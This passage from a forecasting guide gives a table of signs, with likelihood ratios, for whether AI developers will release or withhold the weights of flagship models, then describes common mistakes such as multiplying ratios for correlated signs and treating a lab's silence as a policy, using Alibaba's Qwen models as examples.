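| Final export rules require licences for general-purpose flagships, and officials refuse them | Withholding by all | Strong | Developers would have to obey |
| The developer promises weights for this exact model by a date | Opening | Strong | No such promise has clearly lapsed |
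| No weights after 30 days | Withholding | Moderate | No flagship that opened in 2026 is known to have taken so long |
| The developer promises weights only for smaller models | Withholding | Moderate | Alibaba did this before withholding Qwen3.6-Plus |
| A promised date passes twice | Withholding | Moderate | Plausible but untested |
| No weights in the first two weeks | Withholding | Weak | Most delayed flagships opened |
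| Stricter licence, higher price or no technical report | Withholding | Weak | Open flagships have come with each |
| A specialised model stays closed | Withholding | Weak | Z.ai went on opening its flagships |
| A speech in favour of openness | Opening | Weak | Nobody has to obey it |

An explicit announcement that the weights will stay closed is not in the table because it settles the question.

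### Common mistakes

Multiplying the ratios for several signs overstates the evidence if the signs share a cause. Alibaba promised weights only for smaller Qwen4 models, then released a small one first, and may still have published nothing for Qwen4-Max by day 30. A forecaster who gave these signs ratios of 3, 3 and 4 and multiplied them all would raise the odds of withholding from 2:1 to 72:1, a 99 per cent chance. But a single decision before the launch could have produced all three signs, so it is safer to give the group one ratio, such as the 4 for silence, and stay at 89 per cent. That 4 replaces the earlier ratio of 2 for silence on day 19, because silence on day 30 includes it.

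Forecasters can mistake a lab's silence for a policy. Stan reported that the Qwen4-Max weights were staying closed, but Alibaba's launch post merely omitted them. A forecaster who treated that report as an announcement by Alibaba would have considered the question settled three months early.

A company that withholds one tier of its models may still release others. Five months after withholding Qwen3-Max, Alibaba released the weights of its next flagship, Qwen3.5, on launch day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba releases multimodal Qwen3.5 mixture of experts model* (2026). The 33 per cent base rate therefore applies to the next Max model, while 44 per cent is a better starting point for Alibaba's next flagship of any kind.
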